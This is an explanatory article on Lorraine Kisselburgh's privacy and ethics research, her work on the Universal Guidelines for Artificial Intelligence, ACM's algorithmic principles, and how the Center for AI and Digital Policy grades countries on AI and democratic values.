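# Lorraine Kisselburgh, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and rights-based rules for AI

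## Who is Lorraine Kisselburgh, and what posts has she held in AI policy?

Lorraine Kisselburgh is a social scientist at Purdue University in Indiana who studies privacy, ethics and the social effects of new technologies. She helped draft the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, a set of twelve rights, obligations and prohibitions that appeared in Brussels in October 2018. She was the first chair of the Technology Policy Council at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a scientific and professional society for computing. She sits on the board of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit in Washington, DC that grades national AI policies, trains policy advocates and campaigns for AI law.

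The Universal Guidelines and CAIDP both support rights-based regulation, meaning law that gives people affected by AI enforceable rights and puts matching duties on those who build or use it. If an automated system refuses someone a loan, for example, the applicant can demand an explanation and has somewhere to complain if the bank doesn't give one. A voluntary ethics code would let the bank choose whether to explain.

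Kisselburgh has done almost all of her policy work in drafting groups and councils, whose documents rarely show who wrote which line. Her academic publications are a better guide to her own thinking. Most are about privacy, collaboration, gender in technical careers and teaching ethics to engineers.

### From college computing to the study of privacy

Kisselburgh spent about two decades in computing, where she ran information systems, before she became an academic and began to study how such systems affect people. Accounts of her computing job differ. According to EPIC's *Lorraine Kisselburgh*, a biography from the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, she was chief information officer of a large college for over 20 years. CERIAS's *Lorraine Kisselburgh*, a profile from the information security centre at Purdue where she is a fellow, describes a similar period spent working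 as a programmer and analyst, developing policy and running IT services. The second account probably describes the whole period better, with the senior post as one part of it.

She holds a bachelor's degree from the University of Southern California and a master's and a doctorate from Purdue. After her doctorate, she joined Purdue's communication department in 2008 as an assistant professor. That job seems to have ended by mid-2016, when a conference biography listed only visiting posts at the university, in biomedical engineering, entrepreneurship and information security. A 2022 speaker biography from USENIX, a computing systems association, describes her as a former professor, a lecturer in Purdue's entrepreneurship centre and a CERIAS fellow. Her dated policy posts all come from 2017 or later, so she took them up after her time as a full-time professor.

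Kisselburgh was already writing about privacy as a doctoral student. In October 2006, she published an essay called "Technologies of identification: Geospatial systems and locational privacy". Locational privacy is a person's control over records of where they have been. Such records identify people surprisingly well, even without names, because a phone's location at night and during working hours can show where its owner lives and works.

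In her 2008 dissertation, *The social structure and construction of privacy in sociotechnological realms*, Kisselburgh asked the more basic question of what privacy means once networked technology has changed how people meet, who can see them and who stores information about them. "Sociotechnological" (more often "sociotechnical") describes settings where people and technology shape each other so closely that neither alone can explain the outcome. On a social network site, for example, the settings determine who can see a post, and users change what they write accordingly.

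Kisselburgh first derived seven lenses on privacy from a scheme by the communication scholar Robert Craig, who had sorted theories of communication into several traditions in 1999. The lenses were identity, relational, social, cultural, autonomy, mediated and discursive. The autonomy lens is close to the everyday idea of controlling one's own information. The relational lens concerns what people reveal to, or hold back from, particular others. The discursive lens concerns how people talk about privacy, and so what they take it to be.

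She then ran two empirical studies. One was a network analysis, which maps people as points and their relationships as lines, then measures the pattern. Privacy did not appear to affect the size of a person's network, how densely its members were connected to each other, or the person's position in it. But it did leave distinctive patterns that suggested an effect on clustering, the extent to which groups of contacts stay separate. A private person may therefore have as many contacts as anyone else but keep them apart.

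The other study examined what privacy meant to college-age young adults. Those surveyed were strongly concerned about it, especially about identity theft, electronic fraud and control over access to their information. When she analysed how they talked about privacy, she found them pulled between opposed ideas, such as being in control and being watched. This counts against the common claim that people who grew up online don't care about privacy, at least for the students she studied.

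The dissertation's network result applies fairly directly to automated profiling, though the dissertation isn't about AI. If people protect themselves by keeping colleagues, relatives and friends apart, a system that merges data from all three groups can harm someone without revealing any secrets, because somebody already knew each fact. A law that protects only confidential information wouldn't cover this harm. But one dissertation isn't enough to establish the premise, and Kisselburgh herself called the network evidence preliminary.

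### Teaching engineers to reason about ethics

Her other line of work relevant to AI policy concerns the people who build technology. CERIAS lists a 2016 award from the National Academy of Engineering among her honours. The award was for PRIME Ethics, a course that seven people developed at Purdue, and it came with a place in the academy's collection of exemplary teaching programmes, *Infusing Ethics into the Development of Engineers* (2016).

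The course rests on four principles familiar from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, be just, and respect people's autonomy. Students learn to work out what each principle requires in a specific case and to balance them where they conflict. Brightman, Beever and colleagues, in *PRIME Ethics*, describe six stages for each case:

1. Students learn the facts.
2. Each student investigates the viewpoints of the people with a stake in the outcome.
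3. They compare those viewpoints with their own.
4. They read technical and ethical experts, whose opinions are there to unsettle them.
5. A group of four or five agrees on a decision and justifies it in a report.
6. They look back at how they applied and balanced the principles.

The cases include a hotel walkway collapse in Kansas City, the distribution of heart valves for children, and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In the oil spill case, students have to consider local business owners and marine life as well as BP's executives.

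More than 60 students and practising engineers took successive versions of the course between 2012 and 2015. Their scores rose significantly on a new test of ethical reasoning in engineering. They gained less on the Defining Issues Test, an older and more general measure in which people read moral dilemmas and judge which considerations matter most. In a later five-semester trial with a comparison group, graduate students again improved on the engineering test, but their scores on the general test did not change. The most likely explanation is that the course teaches students to handle engineering cases better without much effect on their moral reasoning in general.

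Kisselburgh was first author, with Hess and three colleagues, of *Assessing a Scaffolded, Interactive, and Reflective Analysis Framework for Developing Ethical Reasoning* (2016), a paper on which parts of the course predicted students' ethical reasoning scores. Students rated three features of the course on a 12-item scale: the support it gave them early on and then withdrew, the interaction with other students, and the reflection. The researchers then used regression to compare these ratings with the scores, controlling for grades, semester and native language. The whole model accounted for 32% of the variation in scores. Reflection was the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.433. This means that a student whose rating of the reflective elements was one standard deviation higher tended to score about 0.43 standard deviations higher, other things being equal.

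That is a respectable association, but it comes from students' own ratings. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who already reasons carefully may get more out of being asked to reflect. It is also awkward that when Brightman and colleagues scored students' answers to new cases in the same project, three components of their reasoning improved significantly but the fourth, reflectivity, did not.

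Most of this is only indirectly connected to AI rules. A course like PRIME Ethics is meant to improve engineers' judgement, but students who take it may still end up working for a firm that ignores their judgement. Rights-based regulation is meant to apply regardless of the engineer's judgement. Kisselburgh has worked on both, and at ACM she also served on the task force for the society's code of ethics, which falls somewhere between the two.

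### Posts at ACM and EPIC

ACM gives these dates for her positions in the society:

| Position | Years |
| --- | --- |
| Member-at-large, US Technology Policy Committee | 2017–2018 |
| Chair, Technology Policy Council | 2019–2021 |
| Member, Policy Award Committee | 2019–2023 |
| Member, TechBriefs Committee | 2020–2023 |
| Past chair, Technology Policy Council | 2021–2025 |
| Chair, Policy Award Committee | 2024–2025 |

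In 2018, EPIC made Kisselburgh its Scholar in Residence. According to its biography of her, she was also on the executive committee of ACM's US policy committee that year and led that committee's working group on Facebook and data privacy. News had just broken that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. She was on the code of ethics task force at the same time. According to *Dr. Lorraine Kisselburgh*, a biography from the AI World Society (AIWS), she helped develop the Universal Guidelines during her residence at EPIC. Marc Rotenberg, a lawyer who had co-founded EPIC in 1994 and was its head at the time, also helped draft the Guidelines. He founded CAIDP in 2020.

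Kisselburgh became chair of ACM's Technology Policy Council when it was new. ACM already had regional policy groups, including the US committee on which she had served. CERIAS's *Lorraine Kisselburgh Named as Chair of New ACM Technology Policy Council* (2020) describes the council as coordinating those groups, setting the agenda for worldwide initiatives and serving as ACM's main point of contact with governments on computing policy. Some of the coordination took place through shared members. In August 2021, ACM listed Kisselburgh and her vice chair, Michel Beaudouin-Lafon, as ex officio members of its European policy committee, which had working groups on subjects including autonomous systems, smart cities and climate change. She was still chair then, but her term had ended by November.

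*Dr. Lorraine Kisselburgh, a leader of Technology Policy of ACM*, AIWS's announcement that she was joining its board on the history of AI, describes ACM's policy work as nonpartisan technical expertise that draws on 100,000 computer scientists and other professionals. The council and committees recruit from those members, but committee members write the policy statements without a vote of the full membership. The statements are also not evidence of the chair's personal beliefs. As chair of the council, Kisselburgh had a say in which subjects ACM took up and publicly represented its policy work, but that influence is different from writing the statements.

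### The Center for AI and Digital Policy

CAIDP began at the Michael Dukakis Institute, a Boston think tank that the former Massachusetts governor chairs. The institute announced on 1 July 2020 that Rotenberg would join it to launch a centre on AI policy (Michael Dukakis Institute, 2020). Dukakis had also co-founded the AI World Society, so Kisselburgh and CAIDP had connections in common from the start. The centre's tasks were to promote an alliance of democracies on digital governance and to assess how countries were handling AI. Rotenberg still signed *CAIDP 2020 The Year in Review* as director of a centre at the institute, and by then his team had reviewed 30 countries and government organisations for its first report. CAIDP has since become a separate non-profit, incorporated in Washington, and obtained charitable tax status in December 2021.

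CAIDP says it aims for a fairer and more accountable society in which technology is based on "fundamental rights, democratic institutions, and the rule of law". It uses the phrase "democratic values" throughout its publications to mean these three things. It advises governments and international organisations, runs a training programme called the AI Policy Clinic, and publishes the CAIDP Index, a yearly report that grades countries. Its first listed goal is to promote the Universal Guidelines.

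Foundations and individuals fund the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). Its named donors include Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Omidyar Network, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Minderoo Foundation, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and two board members, Ivan Fong and Len Kennedy. The donor list names no AI developers, but it includes two anonymous donors and doesn't give amounts.

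Rotenberg and Merve Hickok run the organisation day to day. CAIDP's *Spring 2026 Research Group* (2026) lists Rotenberg as executive director and founder, and Hickok as president and policy director. Christabel Randolph, the associate director, coordinates work on US law, and Grace Thomson directs the clinic. InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP)*, an outside profile, attributes the group's policy goals largely to Rotenberg. The profile isn't fully reliable, since it calls him president, which is Hickok's title, but its account fits the division of jobs.

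On 23 July 2026, CAIDP listed Kisselburgh as one of its fourteen board members, alongside the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Anu Bradford. It did not list her as staff.

Some descriptions also call her a chair of CAIDP, but no source gives the dates of her term. CAIDP named Hickok as chair in its March 2023 complaint about OpenAI to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. CAIDP's board page listed Almudena Arpón de Mendívil as chair on 30 June 2026. By 23 July it listed Arpón de Mendívil without a title and listed nobody as chair. If Kisselburgh was chair before that summer, her term fell either before the 2023 complaint or in the three years after it.

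## What rules for AI has she helped to write and argued for?

The main AI rules Kisselburgh has worked on are the Universal Guidelines, a single page of principles that EPIC drafted in 2018. She argued for them in a 2021 essay with Rotenberg. She also had a smaller part in a statement of principles that ACM issued in 2022.

### How EPIC drafted the Universal Guidelines

EPIC had campaigned since 2014 for algorithmic transparency, the idea that people should be able to find out how automated systems make decisions about them. After the White House held a closed meeting on AI policy in May 2018, EPIC petitioned for public participation along with ACM and other scientific societies. Rotenberg also asked several groups, including EPIC's advisory board, for comments on a page of principles, according to EPIC's *Cynthia Dwork on AI Guidelines*.

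The final text, *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 23 October 2018 under the name of The Public Voice, a civil society coalition that EPIC had set up. The Public Voice had circulated a draft two weeks earlier. The final text added a duty to evaluate a system before using it. Institutions were to avoid "bias" in the draft, but only "unfair bias" in the final text. The draft also banned national governments from keeping any score on their citizens, which would arguably have outlawed school exam marks. The final ban covers only a general-purpose score.

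The drafters also deleted a sentence that would have stopped institutions from using data beyond the purpose they collected it for. That was a loss for the kind of privacy Kisselburgh studied in her dissertation, because such a limit makes it harder to merge records from separate parts of a person's life. Neither version shows who made the changes.

Accounts of who wrote the Guidelines differ slightly. The American Law Institute credits Rotenberg with drafting them. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg (2021) wrote in *Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights* that they both "helped develop" the text with computer scientists and legal experts. Rotenberg probably led the work, with Kisselburgh as one of several contributors.

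Three days after the launch, Kisselburgh signed a longer document, *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), in which EPIC asked the National Science Foundation to adopt the Guidelines. Rotenberg and Haley Hinkle, a clerk at EPIC, also signed it. The passages on whether a system remains valid in a new population read as if a social scientist wrote them, but all three signed the whole document.

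The Guidelines were launched in Brussels at The Public Voice's *AI, Ethics, and Fundamental Rights* (2018), a symposium held during the annual conference of data protection commissioners. Six days earlier, CSISAC, the council that represents civil society at the OECD, had called for signatures in *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). CSISAC also planned to propose the Guidelines as a reference for the OECD's own work on AI.

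Endorsement counts vary because people kept signing. Just before the launch, EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence Public Voice* (2018) reported more than 150 experts and 40 organisations. Within days, EPIC (2018) reported over 200 experts and 50 organisations. In November 2021, Kisselburgh and Rotenberg gave more than 300 experts and 60 organisations. The anniversary page, CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023), lists 76 organisations, but evidently nobody checked every entry, as one is "Nn3rBi4GwJMRk" of Fiji. The 2021 figure is therefore safer. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and Privacy International are on the list. ACM isn't, although Kisselburgh became chair of its policy council the year after the launch.

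### The twelve principles

The Guidelines apply to systems that affect people's rights. They put the main responsibility on the institutions that fund, develop and deploy those systems.

| Kind | Principle | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Transparency | People can know the basis of an AI decision about them |
| Right | Human determination | People can have a person make the final decision |
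| Obligation | Identification | The public must know which institution is responsible |
| Obligation | Fairness | No unfair bias or impermissible discrimination |
| Obligation | Assessment and accountability | Evaluate before deployment; answer for the decisions |
| Obligation | Accuracy, reliability and validity | Ensure all three in decisions |
| Obligation | Data quality | Establish where data came from and that it is relevant |
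| Obligation | Public safety | Assess and control risks from physical devices |
| Obligation | Cybersecurity | Secure systems against attack |
| Obligation | Termination | Shut down a system that humans can no longer control |
| Prohibition | Secret profiling | No secret profiling systems |
| Prohibition | Unitary scoring | No general-purpose government score on each person |

The Public Voice published an explanatory memorandum with the Guidelines, and some of the principles look quite different after reading it.

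The right to transparency covers the factors, logic and techniques behind a decision. Its elements come from older privacy laws, including the US Privacy Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The drafters accepted that an ordinary person may be unable to interpret an explanation of a decision, but they still wanted one to be possible so that someone independent could check the decision. In the comments to the National Science Foundation, Kisselburgh and her co-signatories also wanted individuals to have access to the data and the names of the people involved, and institutions to publish their assessments so that outsiders could spot biases the institution had missed.

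Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist who advised EPIC, told its staff that transparency might be a red herring. She favoured making code available, but she was more interested in testing systems to find out, for example, why a minor difference such as region gives two similar people very different results. Her approach is probably better for a regulator, who can run thousands of cases through a system, but someone who has been turned down for a loan has only their own case and needs the reasons for that decision.

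The right to human determination is harder to apply literally. A self-driving car can't wait for a person to approve its braking. The drafters addressed this in the memorandum by saying that a human must assess the outcome when an automated system fails. This makes the right workable but much narrower, because people can no longer simply insist on a human decision. They must first know that the system failed, and they may have no way of knowing without the explanation that the right to transparency promises. The drafters also set no standard for the review, so a manager might satisfy the rule by glancing at the computer's answer and confirming it.

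### What a rejected job applicant could demand

EPIC's comments cited Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which Reuters had reported on that month. The tool had learned from the records of successful past employees, most of them men, and it favoured male candidates.

Suppose a retailer buys a similar tool from a software company, and the tool rejects a woman's application. Under the Guidelines, she could demand to know who is responsible for the system, which factors counted against her and how the tool used them. She could also ask for a person to make the final decision. If it emerged that the tool had marked her down for attending a women's college, that person should disregard the score and review her application properly.

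Before using the tool, the retailer should also have evaluated its risks, found out where the training data came from and checked that the scores predicted good work among people like its own applicants. It would be responsible for rejecting her even though another company built the software. The software company would have duties too, because the Guidelines cover developers as well as users, but the Guidelines don't specify how the two companies should divide responsibility.

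In EPIC's comments, Kisselburgh and her co-signatories also argued that an employer must stop using a hiring system once an assessment has found it unfair, invalid or discriminatory. They presented this as an application of the termination obligation, but that obligation is about losing control of a system, and a biased hiring tool may be fully under its owner's control. The proposal is sensible but would fit better under the fairness obligation.

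The Guidelines give the applicant no remedy. They name no regulator, deadline or penalty. The drafters wanted governments to adopt the principles in national law, which would have to provide all of these.

### Can a rule require fairness without defining it?

Hardly anyone would defend a penalty for attending a women's college, but Dwork's main objection was to the general rule. She said that when someone asks for a fair algorithm, it is hard to know what they want, because "there is no source of ground truth". Rotenberg suggested that this might be a reason to leave decisions to people. Dwork replied that AI systems were not much worse than people, and that something could be useful without being perfect.

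EPIC's comments include an example that supports her. They cite an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of a program that judges used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica found that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high risk. The program's developer replied that a given score was about equally accurate for both groups, which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

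To see why, imagine two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 people will reoffend, and in the second 20 will. A program flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and in each group 80% of those flagged go on to reoffend. A flag is therefore equally reliable in both groups, and the program also catches 80% of the reoffenders in each. But in the first group it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people who don't reoffend, or 20%, while in the second it wrongly flags 4 of 80, or 5%. Someone has to decide which of these comparisons matters for fairness, because collecting more data won't settle it.

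The drafters conceded much of this. They wrote in the memorandum that there is "no simple answer" to what counts as unfair, that it often depends on context, and that all automated systems reflect bias. On that view, no system could meet the draft's demand for no bias at all, which may be why the final text has "unfair bias". They also wanted institutions to consider existing injustices that a system might make worse.

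This is a reasonable response to Dwork, but it isn't yet a rule a court could enforce. A law would have to set a measure of fairness for each field, or at least specify who sets it.

### Government scores and systems out of control

Most of the obligations concern how to run an AI system, but the ban on unitary scoring bars governments from having one kind of system at all. Such a system gives each person a single score that officials use for many purposes. The drafters worried that this score would determine in advance what happens to someone in unrelated parts of life. For example, a person who falls behind on their taxes might find it harder to rent a flat or travel.

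They limited the ban to national governments because they thought competition and regulation could restrain private scores, while nothing could counterbalance the state. A person can try another bank, for example, but not another government. That seems right about governments but rather optimistic about companies. If most landlords in a city buy the same tenant score, a tenant with a bad score can't do much by trying other landlords.

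In their essay, Kisselburgh and Rotenberg gave the example of China, describing a system that scores people on biometrics and social behaviour and uses the score to determine their job, housing and transport options. The Chinese system was less unified than their description suggested. China had blacklists, company records and local pilot schemes, some of which gave people points, but no single national score for each citizen.

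The termination obligation requires an institution to shut down a system if human control is no longer possible. It is the part of the Guidelines closest to current worries about advanced AI. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg explained that the institution must keep control of the system as a whole, whether that system runs a power grid or a semi-autonomous weapon. This requires more than a "human in the loop", a person who approves individual decisions.

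CAIDP held a conference in Washington on 5 October 2023 for the fifth anniversary of the Guidelines. The agenda, CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023), includes a paper by Heramb Podar on the Guidelines' "blind spot" about existential risks, meaning threats to the survival or long-term future of humanity. The termination obligation partly answers this criticism, as does the drafters' view that a project should not go ahead if an assessment reveals substantial risks. An institution that followed both would do some of what people worried about existential risk ask for.

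The timing of the termination duty is a serious problem. The draft of 9 October required termination if an institution "will lose control" of a system. In the final text, the duty begins when control is no longer possible, and by then the institution may not be able to shut the system down. The developer also judges its own system, which is a weak safeguard if it has spent billions on it. In its comments, EPIC called for research on how to detect a loss of autonomy and how much autonomy is appropriate for different uses. That research would be useful mainly if the duty applied early enough to act on it. Podar still endorsed the Guidelines in 2023, so presumably saw the timing as something to fix.

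Kisselburgh spoke at the same conference, where Hickok interviewed her about the origins of the Guidelines. The speaker biographies in CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI* list her as CAIDP chair, which suggests that she held the post around October 2023, some months after the OpenAI complaint.

### The case for an AI Bill of Rights

After the launch, Kisselburgh kept explaining the Guidelines in public, for instance in *Guiding the Development of AI* (2019), a Firewalls Don't Stop Dragons podcast episode for a general audience. The 2021 essay is the fullest argument for them under her name.

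It was a response to Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson, science advisers to President Biden, who had called for a bill of rights for AI. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg agreed, and pointed out that the Universal Guidelines, with their rights and matching duties, already closely resembled one.

They argued that the "explosion" of AI ethics recommendations had done little to curb unfair business practices or government surveillance. They offered no evidence comparing companies with and without ethics codes, but the claim is plausible because such codes are usually voluntary. The same criticism applies to the Guidelines, which in 2021 had hundreds of endorsements but no legal force. Their argument therefore supports legislation, with the Guidelines as a first draft.

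Kisselburgh and Rotenberg also argued in the essay that AI could favour freedom, pluralism, privacy and dignity, or lead to centralisation and control. They thought the second outcome was more likely without carefully written rules, because "data naturally favors centralization and control".

Kisselburgh and Rotenberg didn't explain the mechanism. One likely reason is that records become more useful when combined, so an organisation that already has a lot of data gains more from the next database than a small one would. Another is cost, since software lets a small staff watch very many people. Neither makes central control inevitable, and they hoped that political leadership and cooperation among like-minded countries could prevent it.

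They made four recommendations to the science advisers:

1. Choose a few clear, powerful principles, and avoid unnecessary qualifiers, loopholes and exceptions.
2. Build on earlier work, including the Universal Guidelines and the international frameworks that followed.
3. Work with both parties in Congress.
4. Don't delay. Automated hiring and performance decisions urgently need to be fairer and more transparent, and independent authorities should scrutinise the use of AI in criminal sentencing.

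The first of these is harder to follow than it sounds. The Guidelines ban only "unfair" bias and "impermissible" discrimination, and require an "adequate" evaluation. A company's lawyers could argue about each of those words for years. The simpler draft was worse, though, because it banned things that no institution could avoid or that nobody wanted to ban. In October 2022, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding document with five principles, including an explanation of automated decisions and access to a human alternative.

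### ACM's principles for algorithms and generative AI

ACM's principles cover many of the same systems, but ACM wrote them largely for the people who build and run those systems. ACM also had some earlier influence on the Universal Guidelines, which list a 2017 statement by its US policy council among their references. ACM announced that statement, which had seven principles, in *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias*.

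Its successor was a joint effort by ACM's US and European committees (ACM, 2022). Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022) were the lead authors of this *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, which set out nine principles. They credited eight others with important contributions and thanked fifteen more, including Kisselburgh and Rotenberg, for comments and other assistance. Kisselburgh, by then past chair of the Technology Policy Council, therefore helped with the statement but was not one of its main contributors.

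Several of its principles have no real equivalent in the Universal Guidelines. The first concerns whether a system has a scientific basis. Baeza-Yates and Matthews give the example of software that infers personality from photographs of faces, which they say nobody should deploy. If the employer used such software on the rejected applicant, she wouldn't need to show that it was biased. Another covers maintenance, because a system can become less accurate as conditions change. Under a third, developers should report estimates of carbon emissions from training and use, and keep those emissions reasonable for the accuracy the task requires.

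ACM was also more specific about when a person should step in. It said a system should indicate a confidence level for each output, and people should intervene when that level is low. This wouldn't catch errors made with high confidence, but it is concrete enough for engineers to implement.

The two texts differ most over explanation. The Universal Guidelines call for an explanation to be possible for every decision. Baeza-Yates and Matthews wanted organisations to be accountable even when nobody can explain in detail how an algorithm reached its result. They also warned against after-the-fact rationalisations, which sound convincing but don't reflect how the system reached its decision. This matters for the right to transparency because an employer could satisfy the applicant with a plausible but inaccurate explanation.

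ACM's language is softer, though. Developers and managers are often only "encouraged" to act, and the statement leaves liability to the law. Baeza-Yates and Matthews did call for public policy to require, or at least encourage, impact assessments and audits, because they thought market forces were unlikely to make companies protect the public when doing so went against the companies' own interests.

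ACM followed this with principles for generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content, on 27 June 2023. ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023), a summary by the society's AI interest group, describes four new principles covering limits on use, ownership, control of personal data, and correctability, which is about fixing a system's errors. The committees adapted four of the 2022 principles and kept the other five. The summary names no individuals, so it doesn't show whether Kisselburgh took part.

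Correctability fills a gap in the Universal Guidelines, whose drafters assumed that AI involves some automated decision-making. A chatbot that falsely tells people that a man has a criminal record has made no decision about him. He could complain about the inaccuracy, but a right to know the basis of a decision, or to have a person make it, would do little to help him, because he needs someone to correct the error.

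Speakers at the 2023 anniversary conference had noticed similar gaps. Brian Zhou and Arik Karim presented a paper on updating the Guidelines for generative AI, and Niharika Gujela and Jens Meijen proposed a new "public good obligation" to cover environmental and informational risks.

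## How does CAIDP grade countries on AI and democratic values?

CAIDP asks the same twelve questions about every country in its index, gives points for the answers, and sorts the countries into five tiers by their totals. April Yoder, a historian at the University of New Haven, was editor-in-chief of the 2025 and 2026 editions. Rotenberg edited the first edition, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), which lists Kisselburgh among its 23 researchers but doesn't give their individual roles. Kisselburgh's only known link to the later editions is through CAIDP's board.

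### From country report to tier

Grading starts with a written report on each country. For the first edition, volunteers searched online for government documents, news and studies by advocacy groups, preferring English versions when available. They presented their drafts to the whole team for discussion at weekly meetings. Rotenberg (2021), in *Digital Humanism Lecture*, also counted 25 outside reviewers.

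The team then answered each question with yes, partly, no or unclear. A yes earned one point and a partly earned half a point. The other two answers earned nothing, and all twelve questions had equal weight. These were the answers for the United States in 2020:

| Question | Answer | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Has the country endorsed the OECD AI Principles? | Yes | 1 |
| 2. Is it implementing them? | Partly | 0.5 |
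| 3. Has it endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights? | Yes | 1 |
| 4. Is it implementing the Declaration? | Yes | 1 |
| 5. Can the public participate meaningfully in making AI policy? | Partly | 0.5 |
| 6. Are AI policy documents readily available? | Yes | 1 |
| 7. Does an independent body oversee AI? | Partly | 0.5 |
| 8. Does national policy include goals such as fairness and accountability? | Yes | 1 |
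| 9. Is there a legal right to algorithmic transparency? | Partly | 0.5 |
| 10. Does it support the Universal Guidelines? | Partly | 0.5 |
| 11. Does it support the Social Contract for the Age of AI? | No | 0 |
| 12. Did its data protection agency sponsor two international resolutions on AI? | No | 0 |
| Total | | 7.5 |

The OECD AI Principles are general standards for trustworthy AI that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2019. The Social Contract is a set of goals from the Boston Global Forum, another of Dukakis's organisations.

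The country report helps explain some of the American answers. The United States probably received a half point for participation because federal agencies had asked for public comments on AI rules, but a national security commission on AI had tried to keep its deliberations secret until a court ruled against it. The half point for transparency is harder to explain, because the country had no general law on the subject. The researchers may have given credit for California's recently passed privacy law, which covered automated decisions.

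The United States scored 7.5 points, which put it in Tier III, the middle tier. CAIDP set the tiers by the distribution of scores and published no fixed cut-offs, so a country's tier depends partly on how other countries score. Germany was alone in Tier I with 10.5 points, and Kazakhstan came last with 2.5. The nominal maximum was 12, but the researchers had decided that no country deserved a full yes on questions 2, 10 or 11, so Germany's score was the highest possible.

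CAIDP added up some scores incorrectly. Italy's answers total 9.5, but CAIDP printed 9.0. Russia's total 6.0, not the printed 5.0, and the correct score would have moved Russia from Tier IV to Tier III, level with Israel and Singapore. CAIDP published every answer, so readers can find such mistakes.

### Six editions and the policy clinics

The index has grown quickly, as the figures in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) and in a presentation on the latest edition by Rotenberg (2026), in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, show:

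| Published | Countries | Contributors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2020 | 30 | 23 |
| February 2022 | 50 | Over 100 |
| 2023 | 75 | About 200 |
| 2024 | 80 | Over 500 |
| April 2025 | 80 | Over 1,000 |
| April 2026 | 90 | 1,483 |

Most of this growth came from CAIDP's AI Policy Clinic. Its participants learn about AI policy partly by doing research for the index, which gives CAIDP researchers in more than 120 countries. The 2025 edition had almost 1,500 pages and more than 7,000 footnotes. The 2026 edition, issued in three volumes, has 1,739 pages and 8,546 footnotes.

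There are still twelve questions, but some have changed. By 2026, a question about the Council of Europe's AI treaty had replaced the one about the Universal Guidelines, and a question about UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had replaced the one about the Social Contract. The last question now covers privacy guidance on AI more broadly. Rotenberg's list of the current questions includes public participation twice and omits the question about policy goals, probably by mistake.

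### The 2026 results

CAIDP launched the 2026 edition in Washington on 9 April. The programme, CAIDP's *Ai and Democratic Values Roundtable* (2026), lists Yoder, Grace Thomson of the clinic and Ren Bin Lee Dixon of CAIDP's policy group as presenters of the edition, but does not list Kisselburgh.

A month later, Rotenberg listed the top-tier countries as Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. He placed France and Germany in Tier II, the United States in Tier III, and China, India and Russia in Tier IV. He named no countries in Tier V.

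The biggest change at the top since 2025 is that South Korea, one of the five leaders CAIDP named that year, has dropped out. The other four remain, and Norway and Switzerland have joined them. Korea can't have dropped for lack of legislation, because Rotenberg counted its AI law among the major new ones. Over a longer period, Germany has fallen from sole leader to the second tier, and India from the third tier to the fourth.

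Rotenberg called the US result a significant downgrade and attributed it to the Trump administration's withdrawal from international commitments, its repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, and its retreat from global leadership on AI. The downgrade returns the country to the tier where it started in 2020. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, suggested that state legislation may have kept the country in the middle of the rankings.

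Rotenberg identified a growing tension between international rules and national control as the main trend in the 2026 edition. He listed new AI laws in China, Japan, Peru, South Korea and Vietnam, and said developing countries were more willing to set their own terms, for instance by restricting the use of their citizens' data to train AI. He considers national control legitimate when people can contest AI decisions in their own courts, but not when a government uses it to hide surveillance from international scrutiny.

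A year earlier, Yoder and Randolph (2025), in *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*, found a near-global consensus on principles, but implementation and enforcement lagged behind. They also reported that 64% of countries with meaningful AI policies were outside Europe and North America, though most of the world's countries are outside those regions too.

### Does the index measure commitments or practice?

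CAIDP grades countries mostly on their commitments, along with some laws and institutions. In the 2020 preface, Rotenberg wrote that endorsement is easy to measure and implementation is "not so much". Only questions 2 and 4 were directly about implementation, and neither separated the countries much. On question 2, about the OECD principles, 29 of the 30 countries were graded "partly". On question 4, about human rights, no country was graded "no", and Rwanda was graded "yes" although Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom, classed it as Not Free.

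CAIDP later changed both questions, as it explained in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023). The human rights answer now follows Freedom House's categories of Free, Partly Free and Not Free. This is an improvement, though the categories measure political freedom in general, not how a government uses AI. CAIDP also gave Canada, France, Japan and Korea full marks for implementing the OECD principles because they had been central to developing and implementing them. This change is less convincing, since a country can help write principles without following them at home.

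Endorsing the OECD principles can also outweigh a lower total on the other questions. In 2020 Saudi Arabia scored 6.0 and Taiwan 5.5, which put Taiwan a tier lower. Saudi Arabia got a full point for endorsement because it belongs to the G20, which had adopted a version of the principles. Taiwan belongs to neither the G20 nor the OECD, so it got no points. Without that question, Taiwan would have been half a point ahead, even though it got only a "partly" for public participation and Saudi Arabia got a "yes".

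The point for endorsing the principles would mean more if they were stricter. Digital Policy Alert describes them as deliberately high-level and short on prescriptive detail, which helps governments with very different policies agree on them. Endorsements also tend to outlast the governments that made them. Rotenberg still counted the United States as a signatory of the Council of Europe treaty, though he complained that the Trump administration had effectively abandoned its commitments.

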